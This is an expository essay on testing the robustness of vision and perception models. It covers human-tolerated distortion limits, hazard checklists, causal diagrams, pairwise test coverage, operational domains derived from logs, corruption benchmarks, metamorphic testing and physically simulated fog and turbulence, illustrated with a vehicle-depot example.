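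Hu and colleagues also compared their rankings with those from two standard benchmarks, ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, which contain images altered at five fixed strengths. ImageNet-C stops short of the limit of what people can tolerate for frost, defocus blur and Gaussian noise, so it can miss failures on images that people still recognise. For brightness, it goes beyond that limit.

The paper's examples of such missed failures are less convincing. One CIFAR-10 model ranked second of seven for JPEG compression, both on the benchmark and for correctness-preservation, but last for prediction-preservation. Its reported figures, 99.4% accuracy on originals, 96.6% on altered images and 93.65% of answers unchanged, are inconsistent. The model changed 6.35% of its answers, and at most 0.6% were wrong to begin with, so at least 5.7% must have changed from right to wrong. Yet the reported error on altered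 images is 3.4%. The limit was 0.60 for both correctness-preservation and prediction-preservation, so a difference in range cannot explain the discrepancy.

In another example, a model ranked first for accuracy under Gaussian noise but fifth of six for consistency. The six models' consistency scores were within 0.13 percentage points of each other, much less than the uncertainty of 0.45 points calculated for ResNet50.

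Consistency should add more information when there are more than two possible answers, because a model can then switch from one wrong answer to another. Shen and colleagues used 16 categories and found that one model was more accurate than another under Gaussian noise but less consistent.

### From a single limit to a curve

A limit does not show how quickly performance falls or what happens beyond it. Shen and colleagues therefore plotted accuracy against visual change over the whole scale from 0 to 1, for people and for models. They recruited 7,718 participants and used 14 transformations. The area under each curve is the average accuracy over the scale.

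They define the Human-Relative Model Robustness Index as

HMRI = 1 − (area by which people lead the model) / (area under the human curve).

An index of 1 means that the model is at least as good as people everywhere on the scale. For median blur, the area under the curve for a standard ResNet50 was 0.532, and its index was 0.635. People did better than the model at every point, so the area under their curve was 0.532/0.635, or about 0.838. The area between the two curves was therefore about 0.306, and 1 − 0.306/0.838 = 0.635.

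None of the 21 models tested reached an accuracy index of 1 for Gaussian noise, but three reached a consistency index of 1. Those three were more accurate than people when visual change exceeded 0.85. Shen and colleagues measure this advantage with a separate index, which takes the area between the model's curve and the human curve where the model's is higher and divides it by the area under the model's curve.

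Hu and colleagues raise the objection that human performance may be too hard for machines to match, but they keep the requirement because they consider the comparison fair. They suggest that training on altered images might enable models to meet the requirement. Shen and colleagues retrained the ResNet50 on about 12,000 images, which raised its index for median blur from 0.635 to 0.828, a large improvement but still short of human performance.

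### When people are the wrong reference

The rule fails when people are poor at the task. Suppose a task has two possible answers and people do no better than guessing on the original images. No alteration can make them worse, so the human-tolerated range covers the whole scale. A model that is 90% accurate on the originals would then have to stay 90% accurate on images with no information left. Before setting a limit, an evaluator should check that people perform well on the originals, under viewing conditions like those of the job. Hu and colleagues showed each image for 200 milliseconds to make the comparison with machines fair, but a driver can look for longer and may tolerate more fog.

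Even medical experts cannot reliably judge an image's usefulness by its appearance. *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that neither subjective ratings nor computed quality scores establish whether an image is suitable for a particular clinical task. The evaluator therefore has to measure diagnostic performance directly.

For radar or infrared sensors, there may be no human performance to measure, and VIF describes human vision. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025), a position paper on cameras, proposes that experts on the sensor, the application and safety work out which disturbances matter within the ODD. This approach could apply to other sensors, but the experts would still have to justify each limit.

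Another option is to set limits by how much error the whole system can tolerate. This works for any sensor, but someone still has to choose the tolerable error. *When and How Severely* (2026) tests driving models this way, allowing noise to increase the error in the planned path by up to 15%. In four of the six driving scenarios with at least 30 clips, the models stayed within 15% even at the highest noise level tested, 70. For lane keeping and following a vehicle, the noise limit was near 50. A single limit per disturbance, whether based on human performance or tolerable error, can therefore be too strict in some situations and too lax in others.

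Some systems should outperform people. A car with radar should brake in fog that blinds its driver, but the requirements cover only the human-tolerated range, which ends where the driver's performance drops. Human performance is also becoming an easier standard to meet in image recognition. *LAION-C* (2025) reports that the best vision models now match or slightly exceed people on heavily distorted images, though people still beat most models on some distortions. Developers of systems that should outperform people can use the human limit as a minimum and set a higher one based on the harm a failure would cause.

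Human performance can also set a pass mark without a scale of distortion. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (2025) discusses measures such as how often drivers err and the distance at which they detect obstacles. Detection distance would suit the depot's comparison with an attentive driver.

### Limits for other objects and tasks

The 2022 limits are based on human recognition of cars, which are large and familiar. A person in dark clothing may become invisible in much lighter fog, so the depot could not use the car limits. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that testers must collect human data for each combination of task, image distribution and transformation, and say that their budget confined them to one class of object.

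*DecompoVision* (Hu, Marsso and colleagues, 2023), a later paper from the same group, extends the method to object detection, where a model must both locate an object and name it. It divides the task into these two parts and sets requirements for each. A model that satisfies the requirements for both parts also satisfies the requirement for the whole task, though a model can satisfy the latter without satisfying both parts. Reusing human data between tasks can cut experiment time by a third. In a test on detecting people, two models had the same overall precision of 0.39. One satisfied the location requirement to a degree of 0.77 and the naming requirement to 0.84, while the other scored 0.81 and 0.73. A developer could use these figures to decide which part to improve.

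Shen and colleagues also found a way to run fewer human experiments. Four kinds of noise all affected people in much the same way, and the same was true within a group of five kinds of blur, so one human experiment could be enough for each group. The models still need a separate test for each kind. Under heavy noise, for example, they did better with uniform noise than with Gaussian noise, while people did about equally well with both.

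It is unclear how well a scale built on human vision suits machines. *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics and Deep Neural Network* (2025) calls it an open question whether quality scores fitted to human ratings track the performance of neural networks. *Image Quality Assessment for Machines* (2025) criticises earlier methods for ignoring where in the image a distortion falls. Visual change also ignores location, so a smear over the sky and a smear over a person can produce similar values. An evaluator who sets a limit for dirt on the depot's cameras should therefore record both the visual change of the whole image and how much of the person remains visible.

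## Anticipating how operational data will vary

Testers can set limits only for conditions that someone has thought of, such as frost or dirt. Operators can name many such conditions, but they know only their own site and its past. Testers therefore also generate possible changes systematically, which they can do by working through a hazard checklist, diagramming causes and effects, combining known conditions, or deriving the range of conditions from logged data. Each method tends to miss conditions that another would catch.

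### Hazard checklists

The process industries developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) in the 1970s to find out what could go wrong in a plant. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) describes how a team combines each main parameter of a process, such as temperature or pressure, with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". Combining "more" with "pressure", for example, prompts the team to discuss what could raise the pressure and what would happen then.

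Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied this method to computer vision in *CV-HAZOP*. They treated vision as a flow of information from light source to algorithm that can be damaged at any point, and divided it into seven locations: light sources, the medium the light passes through (such as air), single objects, groups of objects, the camera's optics, its electronics and the algorithm. They described these locations with 52 parameters and combined each parameter with 17 guide words, including new ones for space and time, which gave 884 combinations. Several experts worked through each location separately and then compared their results. After a year they had 947 meaningful entries, more than the number of combinations because one combination can have several meanings.

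| Location and parameter | Guide word | Meaning | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light source, intensity | More | The light is stronger than expected | Lit objects are overexposed |
| Objects, reflectance | Close | A reflecting object is nearer than expected | The system takes a mirrored scene for a real one |
| Objects, positions | Spatial periodic | Similar objects stand in a regular pattern | The system confuses one object with another |
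| Camera electronics, exposure | Less | The exposure is shorter than expected | Details disappear in the dark |

At the depot, a polished tanker could cause the mirrored scene, and a row of identical trailers could cause the confusion.

To use the checklist, a tester removes the entries that do not apply to the task and looks for at least one test image for each remaining entry. The share of these entries with an image measures how complete the test set is. In a trial on stereo vision, which estimates distance from two cameras, six experts judged 289 of the 947 entries relevant. The best of three well-known datasets, a collection of street scenes, covered 76 of the relevant entries, or 26%.

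The hazards made images harder for six stereo algorithms, whose error rates were 1.05 to 2.23 times as high in the areas that experts had marked as hazardous as in the images overall. Randomly placed boxes of the same size had about the same error rate as the whole image. This confirms that the experts could recognise difficult areas, but Zendel and colleagues did not test whether experts without the checklist would have found fewer.

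People can also read a general entry in different ways. In *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2017) therefore had analysts agree on one precise description for each relevant entry, which produced a list of 117 hazards for stereo vision. They found only 48 of these in the datasets they examined. The missing hazards included dried mud on one lens and a cloud of pollen or small leaves in front of the scene.

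The general checklist kept growing, and *Testing robustness of Computer Vision* (Murschitz, 2018) put it at about 1,500 entries. Hu and colleagues used a version with 1,470 entries to choose image alterations for their experiments with people. They dropped entries about the algorithm, which do not change the image, and entries about the number of cameras or about time, which altering a single image cannot reproduce. That left 954 entries. They then took 50 ready-made image transformations and looked for a matching location, parameter and guide word for each. Defocus blur, for example, matches a change in the camera's focus. They judged 45 of the 50 to be safety-related, meaning that the change could lead to a hazard in real use. Of these, 31 could vary continuously in strength. They kept one per checklist entry, which left the eight used in the experiment.

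The checklist rules out very little as a filter, since 45 of the 50 candidates pass. It is more useful for finding what the ready-made transformations lack. Even if each of the 45 had matched a different entry, more than 900 entries would have had no match, though some entries overlap. Dropping the entries about time also removes entries relevant to the depot, whose cameras record video and may film under flickering lamps.

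The main weakness of this method is that it covers only the parameters the team chooses. If nobody lists the state of the lens, no guide word will lead the team to consider condensation on it. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* adds that the results depend heavily on the analysts' skill and teamwork. The checklist also doesn't include how often each variation occurs, so it cannot show that a hospital will see fewer sick patients in July.

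### Causal diagrams

A checklist treats each change separately, although some changes occur together because they have a common cause. A causal diagram shows these connections. It has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, and the arrows never form a loop. If PAᵢ stands for the direct causes of the variable Xᵢ, the joint probability of all the variables is

p(X₁, …, Xₙ) = p(X₁ | PA₁) · p(X₂ | PA₂) · … · p(Xₙ | PAₙ).

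Each factor describes one *mechanism*, the way a variable responds to its direct causes. The formula P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) is the two-variable case where x causes y.

*Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* (Heyn, Mao and colleagues, 2025) proposes drawing such a diagram before anyone collects data. Engineers identify a mechanism and add its variables and arrows. They then work out which variables the system must observe to avoid learning a misleading association. They also check that the system can observe those variables and that the diagram has no loops.

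The team tried this in three workshops on a Siemens device that clips onto an electric motor and detects cooling faults. The engineers knew that a broken fan blade makes the motor vibrate and can also reduce its cooling, so a model might learn to treat any vibration as a cooling fault. They also knew that the surrounding temperature affects the device's reading, because the sensor is outside the motor. They therefore required the training data to include vibrating motors whose cooling works, and cooling faults at different surrounding temperatures.

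Heyn and colleagues use the diagram to specify data. To anticipate shifts, a tester can go through the same mechanisms and mark which may change between sites:

| Mechanism | Between sites | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature of the surroundings | May change | A bakery is hotter than a cold store |
| How often fan blades break | May change | Dust and maintenance differ |
| How a broken blade affects vibration | May change | The motor may stand on concrete or on a steel frame |
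| How heat travels from the core to the surface | Should stay fixed | The motor has the same design everywhere |

The output is a list of mechanisms to shift in later tests, three in this example. Those tests can also measure the loss from each shift. The fixed mechanism matters too, because data about it from one site should remain valid at another.

These marks are assumptions, some of which can be checked. The motor diagram implies that vibration and surrounding temperature are independent, so Heyn and colleagues suggest monitoring their correlation during operation and raising an alarm if it becomes too strong. A strong correlation would mean the diagram is missing a connection, for instance because heat loosens the fan.

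Heyn and colleagues also propose causing faults at different surrounding temperatures and checking that the detection rate stays the same, but this check doesn't follow from the diagram. The diagram implies that, given the three sensor readings, the model's answer is independent of the surrounding temperature. This is true of any model that receives only those readings, even a useless one. Warmer surroundings change the temperature reading, so the detection rate can change without contradicting the diagram. The test is still worth running because it measures robustness to surrounding temperature directly.

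This approach misses whatever the experts leave out of the diagram. Heyn and colleagues say that engineers still need ways to tell when a diagram contains enough knowledge and to choose between competing diagrams. They describe one prototype and do not measure whether the diagram made the model more robust.

### Combinations of conditions

Conditions that are harmless separately may cause a failure when combined. Kuwajima and colleagues warn that systematically covering a catalogue of conditions leads to a combinatorial explosion. Ten conditions, such as visibility and light, with four levels each give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations.

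*Pairwise coverage*, a much smaller goal, requires every pair of values from any two conditions to occur together in at least one test. Ten conditions with four values each form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs of conditions, each with 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, so there are 45 × 16 = 720 pairs to cover.

Each test sets all ten conditions and so covers 45 pairs of values. Covering all 720 pairs therefore takes at least 720 / 45 = 16 tests, but 16 are not enough. With only 16, every pair would have to occur exactly once, so each value would occur in four tests. Any one test would then share its visibility with three other tests, its light level with three others, and so on for all ten conditions. These would all have to be different tests, because two tests that shared two values would repeat a pair. That would require 30 other tests, but there are only 15.

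Twenty-eight tests are enough. The grid below shows the values of five of the conditions in the first 16 tests. Each cell is one test. Its row gives condition 1, its column gives condition 2, and its three digits give conditions 3, 4 and 5.

| | Condition 2 = 1 | Condition 2 = 2 | Condition 2 = 3 | Condition 2 = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition 1 = 1 | 111 | 222 | 333 | 444 |
| Condition 1 = 2 | 234 | 143 | 412 | 321 |
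| Condition 1 = 3 | 342 | 431 | 124 | 213 |
| Condition 1 = 4 | 423 | 314 | 241 | 132 |

Every pair of values for these five conditions occurs exactly once. Conditions 6 to 10 then copy conditions 1 to 5. This covers all the remaining pairs except unequal values of a condition and its copy, such as visibility at 1 with condition 6 at 2. Twelve more tests cover those by giving conditions 1 to 5 one value and conditions 6 to 10 a different one, which is possible in 4 × 3 = 12 ways. The total is 16 + 12 = 28, so the smallest possible number of tests is between 17 and 28.

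Pairwise tests can miss failures that occur only when three conditions are present at once. A system might detect a person when any two of fog, dark clothing and a wet lens are present, but not when all three are. Ten conditions with four values each have 120 × 64 = 7,680 combinations of three values. Each test contains 120 of them, so 28 tests cover at most 3,360, or 44%.

A single success also proves little about a system that fails only some of the time. If it misses 30% of people under some pair of conditions, it will pass one trial of that pair 70% of the time. Running the depot's 149 approaches for each of the 28 tests would take 4,172 approaches, which is practical only with simulated or altered images. Testers must also exclude impossible pairs, such as snow at 35°C, before they build the set. Otherwise they will have to discard every test that contains one, and will lose any valid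 pairs that appear only in those tests. Pairwise coverage cannot reveal a condition that is missing from the list, or a failure at a visibility between two of the chosen values.

### Deriving an ODD from logged data

A log contains combinations of conditions that occurred, so nobody has to guess which are possible. In January 2026, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center published a method, since revised, for deriving an operational design domain (ODD) from logs.

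Each record is a point whose coordinates are the measured conditions. The method gives every recorded point xᵢ a bell-shaped function, which equals 1 at that point and falls towards 0 with distance:

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ (x − xᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (x − xᵢ)).

The matrix Σᵢ sets the width of the bell in each direction. The method calculates the widths from the spacing of the data, with wider bells where recorded points are close together and narrower ones around isolated points. The *affinity* of a new condition x combines all N bells:

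α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) · (1 − α₂(x)) · … · (1 − α_N(x)).

The condition belongs to the ODD if α(x) ≥ ζ, where ζ is a threshold.

Suppose the depot has recorded visibilities of 100 m and 140 m, and each bell has a width of 20 m. A new visibility of 120 m is 20 m from both, so each bell contributes exp(−½) = 0.607, and the affinity is 1 − 0.393² = 0.85. At 200 m the affinity is 0.01. With a threshold of 0.5, the ODD would include 120 m and exclude 200 m.

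To set the threshold, the developer holds back n records and chooses ε, the largest acceptable probability of wrongly excluding a future record of the same kind. The threshold is the k-th lowest affinity among the held-back records, where k is ε(n + 1) rounded down. For n = 99 and ε = 10%, the threshold is the tenth lowest affinity. The developer can also supply conditions that the ODD must exclude, and the method narrows the nearby bells until those conditions fall outside it.

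Christensen and colleagues tested the method on the vertical and horizontal parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose ODD they already knew. They used 622,110 recorded states for the vertical part and 385,925 for the horizontal. With ε = 10%, the thresholds were 0.9923 and 0.9861. They checked a million test points for each part. More than 99% of the points the method accepted belonged to the known ODD. However, it accepted only 59% of the points in the vertical ODD and 46% of those in the horizontal one, mainly because the records did not cover large parts of either ODD.

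Another test shows how well the method captures relations between conditions. The team removed all records in which the aircraft were within 300 feet of each other vertically and at most 8 seconds from their closest approach. A convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses the remaining points, wrongly included 54.7% of test points from the removed region. The new method wrongly included 4.2% of them, and 0.55% when it was given the removed records as examples of what to exclude.

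A derived ODD describes where data exist, not where the system is safe. Christensen and colleagues point out that it includes any unsafe conditions in the records and leaves out valid conditions that nobody recorded. The limit on wrong exclusions also assumes that future records resemble the held-out ones, so it can fail when the distribution shifts. The researchers have not tested the method under such a shift.

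### Where experts and data disagree

Experts often leave out relations between conditions, such as the one between snow and temperature, which the depot's logs would show. Logs leave out whatever has not happened yet. A condition that does not appear in 365 days of records could still occur on up to about three days a year, at the 95% confidence level and assuming that the days are independent. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) points out that some conditions are also missing because recording them would be dangerous or expensive. Experts can fill some of these gaps. For example, they may know that the depot will buy new cameras in spring.

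Hodge and colleagues use traffic signs to illustrate the difference between a condition outside the ODD and one that is poorly represented in the data. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the car may not recognise the sign if only a few training images contain it.

Comparing the two versions of an ODD shows the tester which conditions to investigate. If the experts include a condition that the logs lack, it may be impossible, like snow at 35°C, or merely unrecorded, like fog with 60 m visibility in a mild year. The logs look the same in both cases, so someone who understands the site has to decide which it is. The tester can then add a relation to the ODD to rule out an impossible combination, or cover an unrecorded one with a staged test or altered images. If the logs include a condition that the experts excluded, either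 the experts overlooked it or the drivers are breaking a rule, for example by working in fog that should have stopped them. Christensen and colleagues also intend their method to support expert work, not replace it.

### The objection from rare, severe cases

This effort could still go into the wrong cases. Rostamzadeh and colleagues argue that thinking about tests in terms of distributions discourages developers from looking for rare failures with severe consequences. Matching the test set to the operating conditions does not solve this, because the 1% of cases that a 99% accurate system gets wrong may include the most dangerous ones.

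The paper recommends borrowing from software engineering, where testers write *unit tests* that check small pieces of code for specific failures. For a machine learning system, testers would design cases around particular dangers, rank the cases by how severe a failure would be, and also test the model together with the other components it will work with. The paper reports no experiment, so it does not show how many dangerous faults such tests would find.

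The objection is correct about accuracy, but a distribution can take severity into account if the loss does. Suppose that 99.9% of approaches at the depot are ordinary. The system fails in 1% of these, at an average cost of 1 unit. In the other 0.1%, a mechanic is crouching behind a trailer, and the system fails in 40% of these cases at a cost of 500 units. The overall error rate is

0.999 × 1% + 0.001 × 40% = 0.999% + 0.04% = 1.04%,

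so the crouching mechanics account for only 4% of the errors. The average cost per approach is

0.999 × 0.01 × 1 + 0.001 × 0.4 × 500 = 0.01 + 0.2 = 0.21,

and they account for 95% of it.

This calculation requires a frequency and a cost for every rare case, and both may be guesses. If mechanics crouch there ten times as often as the company believes, the average cost is nearly ten times the company's estimate. Random sampling is little help in measuring the failure rate, since collecting 149 such cases would take about 149,000 approaches. The tester should stage them deliberately and report the result separately, so that it isn't averaged with thousands of easy successes.

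Hazard checklists work well for finding these cases because a team can go through the guide words without asking how likely each deviation is. Kuwajima and colleagues note that CV-HAZOP also lets testers assign a criticality to each risk and calculate how much of the total criticality their tests cover. If three risks have criticalities of 10, 3 and 1, tests for the last two cover two thirds of the risks but only 4/14, or 29%, of the criticality.

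How often a situation occurs still matters when the developer decides what to change. A system that brakes for every shadow behind a trailer might protect the crouching mechanic, but it would stop so often that drivers would switch it off. The tester therefore needs both the staged cases and a realistic sample of ordinary driving, with a separate pass mark for each.

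## Altering individual inputs

The depot has too few foggy dawns to rely on tests in real fog alone. Altering existing images is much cheaper and is the most common stress test. The evaluator takes test images with known answers, adds an effect such as noise, blur, haze or dim light at several severities, runs the model on each altered set and plots its performance against severity. The images don't need new labels as long as the alteration leaves the correct answer unchanged. The scene and camera position stay the same, so any change in performance comes from the alteration. Testers alter sound recordings and text prompts in the same way.

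Brown and colleagues call the plot a *robustness curve*. They recommend choosing the model that tolerates the largest changes before its performance falls below the required level. The horizontal axis shows the size of the alteration, such as the angle of a rotation. For changes to pixel values, the measure is often the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between the pixel values of the original and altered images.

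### Reading the curve

Suppose an evaluator tests two image classifiers against a requirement of 85% accuracy:

| | Clean | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 | Mean of 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 94% | 92% | 88% | 79% | 61% | 38% | 71.6% |
| Model B | 82% | 80% | 77% | 72% | 67% | 62% | 71.6% |

Model A's mean on the altered images is (92 + 88 + 79 + 61 + 38) / 5 = 71.6%. The mean does not show that A meets the requirement at severities 1 and 2 and fails it from severity 3 onwards. Model B has the same mean but never meets the requirement, even on clean images. An operator whose conditions stay within severity 2 can use A but not B.

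The mean also gives every severity equal weight, which seldom matches a real site. Suppose 60% of the operator's pictures are clean, 25% are at severity 1, 10% at severity 2, 4% at severity 3 and 1% at severity 4. Model A's expected accuracy is then

0.60 × 94 + 0.25 × 92 + 0.10 × 88 + 0.04 × 79 + 0.01 × 61 = 92.0%.

The operator needs this figure to estimate the total number of errors, and the curve to decide when to stop relying on the system.

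Each point on the curve also has a sampling error. With 1,000 test images, A's 88% at severity 2 has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points at the 95% confidence level, so even the low end of the range is above the required 85%. With 300 images, the margin is 3.7 points, so the evaluator could not be confident that A meets the requirement.

### ImageNet-C and mean corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C, which standardised this kind of test for image classifiers. They applied 15 alterations, which they call corruptions, to ImageNet's validation images:

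- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption has five severities, which makes 75 altered versions of the image set.

Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. If E(f, s, c) is the error rate of model f at severity s of corruption c, the *corruption error* is

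CE(f, c) = [E(f, 1, c) + … + E(f, 5, c)] / [E(AlexNet, 1, c) + … + E(AlexNet, 5, c)].

The *mean corruption error* (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors, usually written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better.

Model A's error rates in the table are 8, 12, 21, 39 and 62%, which add up to 142. If the baseline's error rates are 20, 30, 45, 65 and 85%, which add up to 245, A's corruption error is 142/245 = 58%. Model B's errors also add up to 142, so its corruption error is the same.

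A second measure, the *relative* corruption error, first subtracts the error on clean images at each severity. The baseline's clean error is 15%, so A's relative error is (142 − 5 × 6) / (245 − 5 × 15) = 112/170 = 66%, and B's is (142 − 5 × 18)/170 = 31%. B degrades more gently, but a buyer relying on this measure could wrongly choose B, whose accuracy never reaches 85%.

The two measures also diverged in the original results. ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7, so it made fewer errors than AlexNet, but its relative score of 105.0 means it lost slightly more accuracy when images were corrupted. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that most of the apparent progress in robustness came from better accuracy on clean images. Averaging over corruptions can also hide weaknesses. SqueezeNet, a small network, had an mCE of 104.4, close to AlexNet's, but made 34% more errors than AlexNet on JPEG-compressed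 images.

These scores come from models that are now many years old, and the best vision models have since matched people on LAION-C's heavily distorted images. Many current models train on huge collections of web images, including plenty that are blurred, dark or compressed, so their training data probably covers most of ImageNet-C's corruptions. A good ImageNet-C score is therefore weak evidence that a current model can handle unfamiliar conditions.

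Comparing published scores also requires care. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers had used slightly different procedures for ImageNet-C, and reports the plain average error beside the mCE. Hendrycks and Dietterich also saved every altered image in the standard files with light JPEG compression, so the files mix the effects of compression with those of the intended alteration.

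### Metamorphic testing

*Metamorphic testing* can use unlabelled inputs, such as the thousands of pictures an operator may have from its own site. The tester states a relation that should hold between the model's outputs for an original input and an altered one, then counts violations. For example, slightly brightening a picture should not change the answer, and mirroring it should mirror the box around each detected person. A model that prices flats should not lower its estimate when only the floor area increases. Prediction-preservation, the requirement that answers stay the same within human limits, is one such relation.

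If the relation is right, every violation reveals an error, because when a model gives different answers to two pictures with the same correct answer, at least one of its answers is wrong. If this happens for 12% of pairs, the error rates on the original and altered pictures must add up to at least 12%, so at least one of the two rates is 6% or more.

Hendrycks and Dietterich built a companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, that works without labels. It contains sequences of more than 30 frames in which a picture changes slightly from one frame to the next, for example by sliding one pixel sideways. For m sequences of n frames, the *flip probability* is

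FP = (number of adjacent frames with different answers) / (m × (n − 1)).

When the object gradually changed size, ResNet-18 had a flip probability of 15.6%, meaning its answer changed nearly five times in 30 steps. For the noise sequences, Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each frame with the clean original rather than the previous frame, because the noise in one frame is unrelated to the noise in the next.

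Passing a metamorphic test is much weaker evidence than failing one, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) applied six mild alterations to several sets of images. On retinal scans, seven models were right only 57 to 66% of the time but kept 91 to 94% of their answers. One alteration, a rotation of 2 degrees, left these tiny scans unchanged, so it could not change any answers. Without it, the models kept 90 to 92% of their answers. Among predictions with a stated confidence of at least 90%, stability separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.508.

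### Severity in physical units

A yard manager cannot tell whether the depot ever has "severity 3" fog. Software that simulates the air and the camera can express severity in units that someone can measure on site. One open-source example is the Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK, 2026), which the company Kitware develops with funding from the US Defense Department. NRTK's *Operational Risk Factors in Computer Vision* lists conditions that an operator might report, along with the matching alterations and their settings. For water on the lens, for example, the tester sets the size and number of drops.

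Ordinary image-editing software changes the finished picture. As NRTK's *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision* explains, the toolkit can also simulate changes before the light reaches the sensor and inside the sensor itself. It does this with pyBSM, a program that models how light passes through air and a lens and becomes electric charge. NRTK's *Atmospheric Turbulence Simulation Module* and NRTK's *Sensor Noise and Resolution Effects Simulation Module* give these sample values:

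| Effect | Setting | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbulent air | Refractive-index structure parameter at 1 m height | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 5 × 10⁻¹² |
| Overheated sensor | Dark current, in electrons per second | 10¹¹ | 3 × 10¹¹ | 10¹² |
| Noisy electronics | Read noise, in electrons | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Coarse sensor | Pixel spacing, in micrometres | 200 | 300 | 500 |

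The refractive-index structure parameter measures how unevenly the air bends light, an effect familiar as shimmer above a hot road. Its unit is m^(−2/3).

NRTK's *Demonstrating Atmospheric Turbulence Perturbations* tests an object detector on one drone photograph, in which the detector found 15 cars, five people, two trucks and a motorcycle. The test altered the photograph at 30 evenly spaced turbulence values from 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 1.7 × 10⁻¹² and compared the detections with those on the original, which makes it a metamorphic test. The score was mean average precision, which combines missed objects and false detections and equals 1 when the two sets of detections agree. It fell steeply at first and was about 0 at 1.6 × 10⁻¹². The detector recognised people and cars at higher turbulence than trucks and the motorcycle, but a single photograph with one motorcycle is too little evidence for a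 general ranking.

Agreement had disappeared at a turbulence value that the table places between "light" and "medium". The demonstration assumes a camera 250 m above the ground, while the turbulence module's code example has one at 50 m. Turbulence has more effect over a longer path, so a test report needs to state the distance as well as the turbulence.

Physical units also make implausible settings easier to spot. The "light" read noise is 500,000 electrons, but by default a simulated pixel can hold only 100,000. The module's code example, which simulates moderate sensor noise, uses 25 electrons. A tester who saw only the word "light" might conclude that the model had failed under easy conditions.

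Not every NRTK effect has a unit. NRTK's *Haze Simulation Module* sets haze with a plain number and by default treats everything in the picture as equally far away. That cannot test the depot's requirement, which covers visibility from 50 to 1,000 m. Hefny, Dantu and Ko (2026), in *SLAM Adversarial Lab*, instead set fog by visibility in metres. They use Koschmieder's model, which in its usual form gives the share of an object's light that remains at distance d as

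t = exp(−3.912 · d / V),

where V is the visibility. The altered pixel is t × (original pixel) + (1 − t) × (fog colour).

At a visibility of 50 m, the depot's lower limit, a person 20 m away keeps exp(−1.56) = 21% of their contrast, and a person 5 m away keeps 68%. At a visibility of 1,000 m, the person at 20 m keeps 92%. The calculation requires the distance to every point in the picture. If a dataset doesn't include distances, Hefny and colleagues calculate them from a pair of cameras or estimate them from a single image. Errors in these distances make the fog too thick or too thin in places.

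### Searching for the point of failure

Hefny and colleagues tested programs for visual SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping), which use a moving camera to map the surroundings and work out the camera's own position. The researchers used *bisection* to find the visibility at which a program fails, repeatedly halving the interval between a visibility at which it passes and one at which it fails.

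In their illustration, a program fails if its position error exceeds 1.5 m. It fails at a visibility of 10 m, where the error is 2.3 m, and passes at 20 m, where the error is 0.8 m. It also passes the next two tests, at 15 m (error 1.1 m) and 12 m (error 1.4 m), so the limit lies between 10 and 12 m. For the depot's range of 50 to 1,000 m, bisection would find the limit to within 2 m in 11 runs, while testing every 2 m would take 476 runs.

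Testing at only a few fixed severities can easily miss a sharp drop in performance. In simulated fog at night, the error of ORB-SLAM3, a widely used program, rose about 93-fold when visibility changed by 3 m.

Bisection is reliable only if performance gets steadily worse with severity, which does not always happen. In *Failure or Drift?*, Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper (2026) found that the position error of the program DROID-SLAM fell from 111.9 m in the lightest simulated rain to 87.9 m in the heaviest. They attribute this to changes in which parts of the image the program could still use. A tester should therefore try several widely spaced severities before starting a bisection.

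The curve can also mislead if the tester leaves out runs with no result. An older program, ORB-SLAM2, returned no usable path in 26 of 63 runs on images with simple alterations, and an average over completed runs would exclude these worst failures. Two newer programs, DROID-SLAM and DPVO, always returned a path, but under more elaborate alterations it was often more than 100 m off. The tester should plot the share of completed runs beside the error, because a vehicle can switch to another sensor when it receives no position but may act on a wrong one.

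### What can invalidate the test

An alteration can remove the evidence for the correct answer. At a visibility of 10 m, a person 20 m away keeps only 0.04% of their contrast, which is less than one of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image. No model could find that person. The failure still matters to the depot, because braking would be right, but it comes from a limit of the camera that a better model could not overcome. The tester should therefore check altered images against the limits of human perception or have someone label a sample without seeing the original answers. This check is even more important with generative models, because they can redraw an entire scene.

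Kalita and Singh used a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, to do the labelling. It gave the original label to all 360 altered images and all 60 unaltered ones. That is reassuring overall, but each alteration was tested on only 20 images per dataset, and 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14% at the 95% confidence level. The check also did not cover the retinal scans.

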